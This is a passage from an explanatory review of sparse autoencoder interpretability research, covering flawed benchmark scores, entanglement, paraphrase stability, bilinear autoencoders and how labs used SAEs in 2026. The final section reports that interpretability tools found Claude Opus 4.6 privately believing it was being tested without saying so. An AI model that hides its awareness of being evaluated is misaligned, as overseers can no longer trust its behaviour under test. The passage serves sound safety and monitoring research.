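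Two other SAEBench scores had worse problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the coordinates most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the coordinates that matter most for one class and checks whether probes for other classes keep working. When Chanin switched off 500 coordinates at a time, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, the spurious correlation removal score fell as the SAEs' true quality rose, and Chanin advises against using either score.

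The remaining tests could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained each of four versions of the Matryoshka design three times. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best version was different in each of the three training runs. Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ about this much, so some published improvements may come from a lucky random seed, as with the β-VAE.

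### One concept, many coordinates

All of these tests cover one concept at a time or average over many. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how coordinates affect several known concepts at once. They generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-70M.

The SAEs looked well disentangled by their DCI scores. Most coordinates were informative about only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept from the whole code. However, completeness was low because the information about each concept was spread over several coordinates, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

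Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without changing the others. For each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", they found the coordinate that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on other concepts.

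Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. This sum covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a typical side effect is only about half as large as the intended one. That is still too large for a coordinate that supposedly controls only sentiment.

Each coordinate affected several concepts by itself, even though it was informative about only one. When Mueller and colleagues changed two coordinates together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so interactions between coordinates did not cause these side effects.

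The coordinate that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that these two kinds of coordinate hardly overlap and that SAEs work well for steering if researchers choose the right coordinates. This is a serious defence of SAEs, but it also means that a description of what activates a coordinate is a poor guide to what changing it will do.

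The test is limited because it used sentences much less varied than ordinary text and measured effects with probes instead of having people read the model's output. Supervised probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend probes to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for, which leaves SAEs useful mainly for finding unexpected ones.

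### Yellow shovels and paraphrases

If each coordinate stood for one concept, the code for "yellow shovel" should contain the coordinates for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and looking only at the code for the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the coordinates active for the noun alone switched off, and the share grew with each adjective.

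This can happen without any loss of information, as in the layer h₁ to h₄ from the two-pixel example, which has one unit for each combination of position and brightness. Changing a spot on the left from light to dark switches off the only active unit, even though the position stays the same. A wide code may also have coordinates for particular combinations of concepts instead of individual concepts.

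The language model may also cause the loss, since it can represent a noun differently after an adjective. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost coordinates had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had often computed the information and then stopped representing it. Bolik and colleagues also found that most of these had fallen to around zero before the activation step, and few were strongly negative. For TopK, some loss is unavoidable because a new coordinate can become active only if another switches off.

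Bolik and colleagues also compared the codes with human judgments. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their active coordinates, then checked whether words from the same category, such as birds or tools, grouped together. The overlap grouped words no better than the original activations did. It also had almost no relation to people's judgments of how typical an example is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds.

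Rewording a sentence can switch off coordinates too. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model, and tested them on paraphrases. Rare coordinates, meaning those active for between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active after a paraphrase 65% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active coordinates, and 50% of the time when it allowed 128.

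The setting with the most active coordinates scored best on reconstruction, the usual measure, but was the least stable. TopK keeps only the highest-ranked coordinates, and rare ones often rank just above the cutoff, so a small change in the activation can switch them off. Some of them may respond to particular words and should switch off when those words change. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active coordinates ranked above the closest inactive ones when the wording changes. This raised the stability of rare coordinates by about nine percentage points while reducing reconstruction quality only slightly.

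### Controlling false discoveries

With thousands of coordinates, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries:

1. Create a fake copy of each coordinate. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but no information about the label beyond what the originals contain.
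2. Train one linear probe on the originals and the copies together.
3. For each coordinate, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's weight. If the coordinate is useless, the result W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Keep every coordinate with W above a threshold t. The number of coordinates with W below −t estimates how many of those are false discoveries.

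Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active coordinates of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using movie reviews labeled as positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, it kept 129 coordinates, of which about 13 might be false.

The other 383 may track something other than sentiment, or overlap with coordinates that the method kept, so they are not necessarily the "noise or spurious correlations" that Enkhbayar describes. The guarantee also requires a good model of how the coordinates are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for values that are mostly zero.

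Knockoffs would not solve the problem that the random baselines exposed. A coordinate with a random input direction can have a real, repeatable correlation with sentiment, because sentiment affects the activation in many directions. The method could correctly keep such a coordinate even if the coordinate matches no feature of the model.

### Groups and curves instead of single directions

Another reply is that SAEs learn concepts in groups of coordinates, so single coordinates are the wrong thing to test. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers name and edit coordinates one at a time, and that probing with five coordinates still gave the trained SAEs only a modest advantage. However, that advantage was 0.05, compared with 0.03 for one coordinate (see the table above), which slightly supports the group view.

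*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for groups in which the coordinates together describe a mixture, such as a model's uncertainty between three possibilities, and found 13 candidates in Gemma-2-9B. In five of them, the position within the mixture predicted the model's next token better than any single coordinate did. None of three random groups passed this test, but the comparison is weak because, if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would still fail 23% of the time. Editing did not clearly separate the candidates from the random groups either.

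Bilinear autoencoders build groups and curves into the coordinates themselves. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the weighted sum that an ordinary SAE computes with a quadratic function of the activation:

z = xᵀWx = Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ·x)²

The vectors vⱼ are directions in the activation space, and the numbers λⱼ can be positive or negative. An ordinary coordinate is active on one side of a hyperplane, but a quadratic one can be active inside or outside an ellipsoid or another curved region. Researchers can work out the region's shape from the weights alone.

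For the two-pixel images, the single quadratic coordinate x₂² − x₁² is +1 for a spot on the right and −1 for a spot on the left, a distinction no linear coordinate can make. But squaring discards the sign, so light and dark spots on the same side get the same value. The whole autoencoder has this limitation because it reconstructs the products of pairs of inputs, which are identical for x and −x, instead of the inputs themselves.

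Dooms and colleagues report that curved structures are common in language models and that coordinates combining several directions reconstruct them better. Their examples from Qwen 3.5 include a coordinate for years and one for words related to the United States. Because they picked these examples by hand, the examples show that such coordinates exist but not how common they are. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape found the same subspace but divided it into different coordinates, so the coordinates depend partly on the autoencoder's design and not only on the language model.

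### How laboratories use SAEs in 2026

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop SAEs have moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In March 2025 the team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how, by December 2025, the team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. In one example from the talk, the useful tool was the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, which is much simpler than an SAE.

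Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team has turned over the past year from trying to fully decompose models toward research that could help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehavior by AI models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. This change of goals is not by itself evidence against SAEs, which Anthropic researchers were still using in 2026.

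Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, call SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behavior. Researchers start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which coordinates were active. These can point to distress, for example, or to the model's awareness that it is being tested. A coordinate can be a useful lead here even if it does not exactly match a true feature, as long as researchers check it by other means.

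Der and colleagues also point out that even a short conversation produces thousands of active coordinates or more, many of which concern grammar or particular words. To address this, they average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest coordinates concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one's concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the new SAE's descriptions over the ordinary one's 77% of the time. But when it used the new descriptions to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE, so averaging loses detail.

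Anthropic has also developed an autoencoder whose code is ordinary text, which people can read directly. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The motivation was that SAEs had taught Anthropic's researchers a great deal, but their outputs still needed interpretation (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used the new method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Because training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly require the descriptions to be true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.
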